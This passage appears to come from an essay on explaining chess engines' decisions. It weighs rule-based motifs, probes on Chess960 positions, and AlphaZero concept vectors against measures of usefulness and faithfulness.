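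They measured success in two ways, on 325,830 positions from online games. *Coverage* is the share of positions that a rule matches. It ranged from almost none for discovered checks to 96% for threats. *Divergence* is how much worse a rule's moves are than an engine's best move. If a rule suggests several moves, their errors are added up after dividing the i-th move's error by log₂(1 + i). For example, if the first move's error is 100 hundredths of a pawn and the second's is 60, the divergence is 100/1 + 60/1.58, or about 138.

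All seven rules diverged more from Stockfish than a rule that picks legal moves at random, with values from 339 to 748 compared with 328 for the random rule. Five of the seven diverged less than the random rule from a beginner-strength version of Maia, an engine that imitates human play. Krishnan and Martens conclude that the rules resemble a beginner's play.

But the comparison with random moves may be unfair to the rules. A rule could suggest up to three moves, while the random rule seems to have suggested one. Three moves that each lose 200 give a divergence of about 426, which looks worse than the random rule's 328 even though each move is better than the average random move. Krishnan and Martens planned to test the rules by adding them to an engine and left studies with people for later, and nobody has shown that a player would learn anything from the rules.

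### Human concepts on shuffled boards

Explaining a policy in familiar words assumes that the network uses roughly the same concepts as the listener. The Chess960 experiment by Lomasov and colleagues is relevant to this assumption. Their 270-million-parameter network plays standard chess at a rating of about 2750, but drops to near amateur level from the shuffled starting positions of Chess960. A person who had learned to control the centre as a general principle could still apply it there. The network learned by imitation, not reinforcement, so this result is only weak evidence about what self-play produces.

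The probes' accuracy also fell on the shuffled positions, but less sharply than the quality of play. Training the probes on both standard and shuffled positions restored most of the lost accuracy. On knight outposts, accuracy was 82.2% with the mixture, close to the 83.6% for standard chess alone. However, the test for the mixture also included standard positions, where the probes already worked well. The results also don't compare these probes with probes on the raw board, so part of the accuracy may come from the layout of the pieces rather than from anything the network computed.

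Someone who explained the network's moves by saying that it values outposts would expect it to play Chess960 much better than it does, whether or not it has a general concept of an outpost.

### Must a useful explanation be true of the network?

Schut and colleagues make usefulness part of their definition of a concept, which has to help another player solve a task. A chess student has no obvious reason to ask for more. If a motif helps the student choose better moves, it doesn't matter to them whether the engine computed it, and they can always check the advice against the engine. On this view, whether an explanation is faithful to the engine's computation is a separate question, and Press and Golubev leave it aside for that reason.

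A network's mistakes show most clearly why explanations should be faithful. In the position that Sandmann and colleagues studied, the best move was a rook sacrifice, but Leela's network played a quiet king move. A good coach would say that the sacrifice wins the queen, which is true and useful but would lead a listener to expect the network to play it. The faithful explanation is that a preference for safety, arising late in the network's computation, outweighs the sacrifice line it has already computed. This explanation predicts the mistake but teaches the listener very little about chess.

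So the disagreement is partly about what explanations are for. The LessWrong post *unsupervised methods for concept discovery in alphazero* connects the AlphaZero work with efforts to find out what a superhuman system knows and to monitor how it behaves. An explanation that helped people but misdescribed the system would be of little use in those efforts, and might be worse than no explanation.

Success in teaching is weaker evidence of faithfulness than it may seem. The checkpoint pupils learned from the final network's move probabilities, and the grandmasters learned from AlphaZero's own continuations. Both contain good chess, so they could help people or networks learn even if AlphaZero doesn't use the concept vector that selected the positions. The vector does at least come from the network's activations, unlike BinProp's motifs or the logic rules. But its value only has to be larger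 along one line of play than another, and a by-product of the network's real computation could meet that condition.

Schut and colleagues tested in the preprint whether strengthening a concept vector changes AlphaZero's move, but they used concepts that people had labelled rather than the ones the study had discovered. A stronger test would weaken a discovered vector and check whether the network stops finding the moves in that concept's puzzles while still playing well in other positions. If it did, the puzzles given to the grandmasters would teach a concept that AlphaZero actually uses.

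Measures of usefulness also disagree. Press and Golubev describe a method by Cui, Ling and Ng (2026) in which a language model turns an engine's lines into a written plan, and people or other language models then try to follow the plan in chess puzzles. Press and Golubev adapted the method and scored its plans as motifs, and the result was 0.024, slightly less than direct prompting. A plan for meeting particular replies may be very helpful in one position without describing any feature that holds on other boards, so a low score here doesn't show that a player couldn't use the plan.
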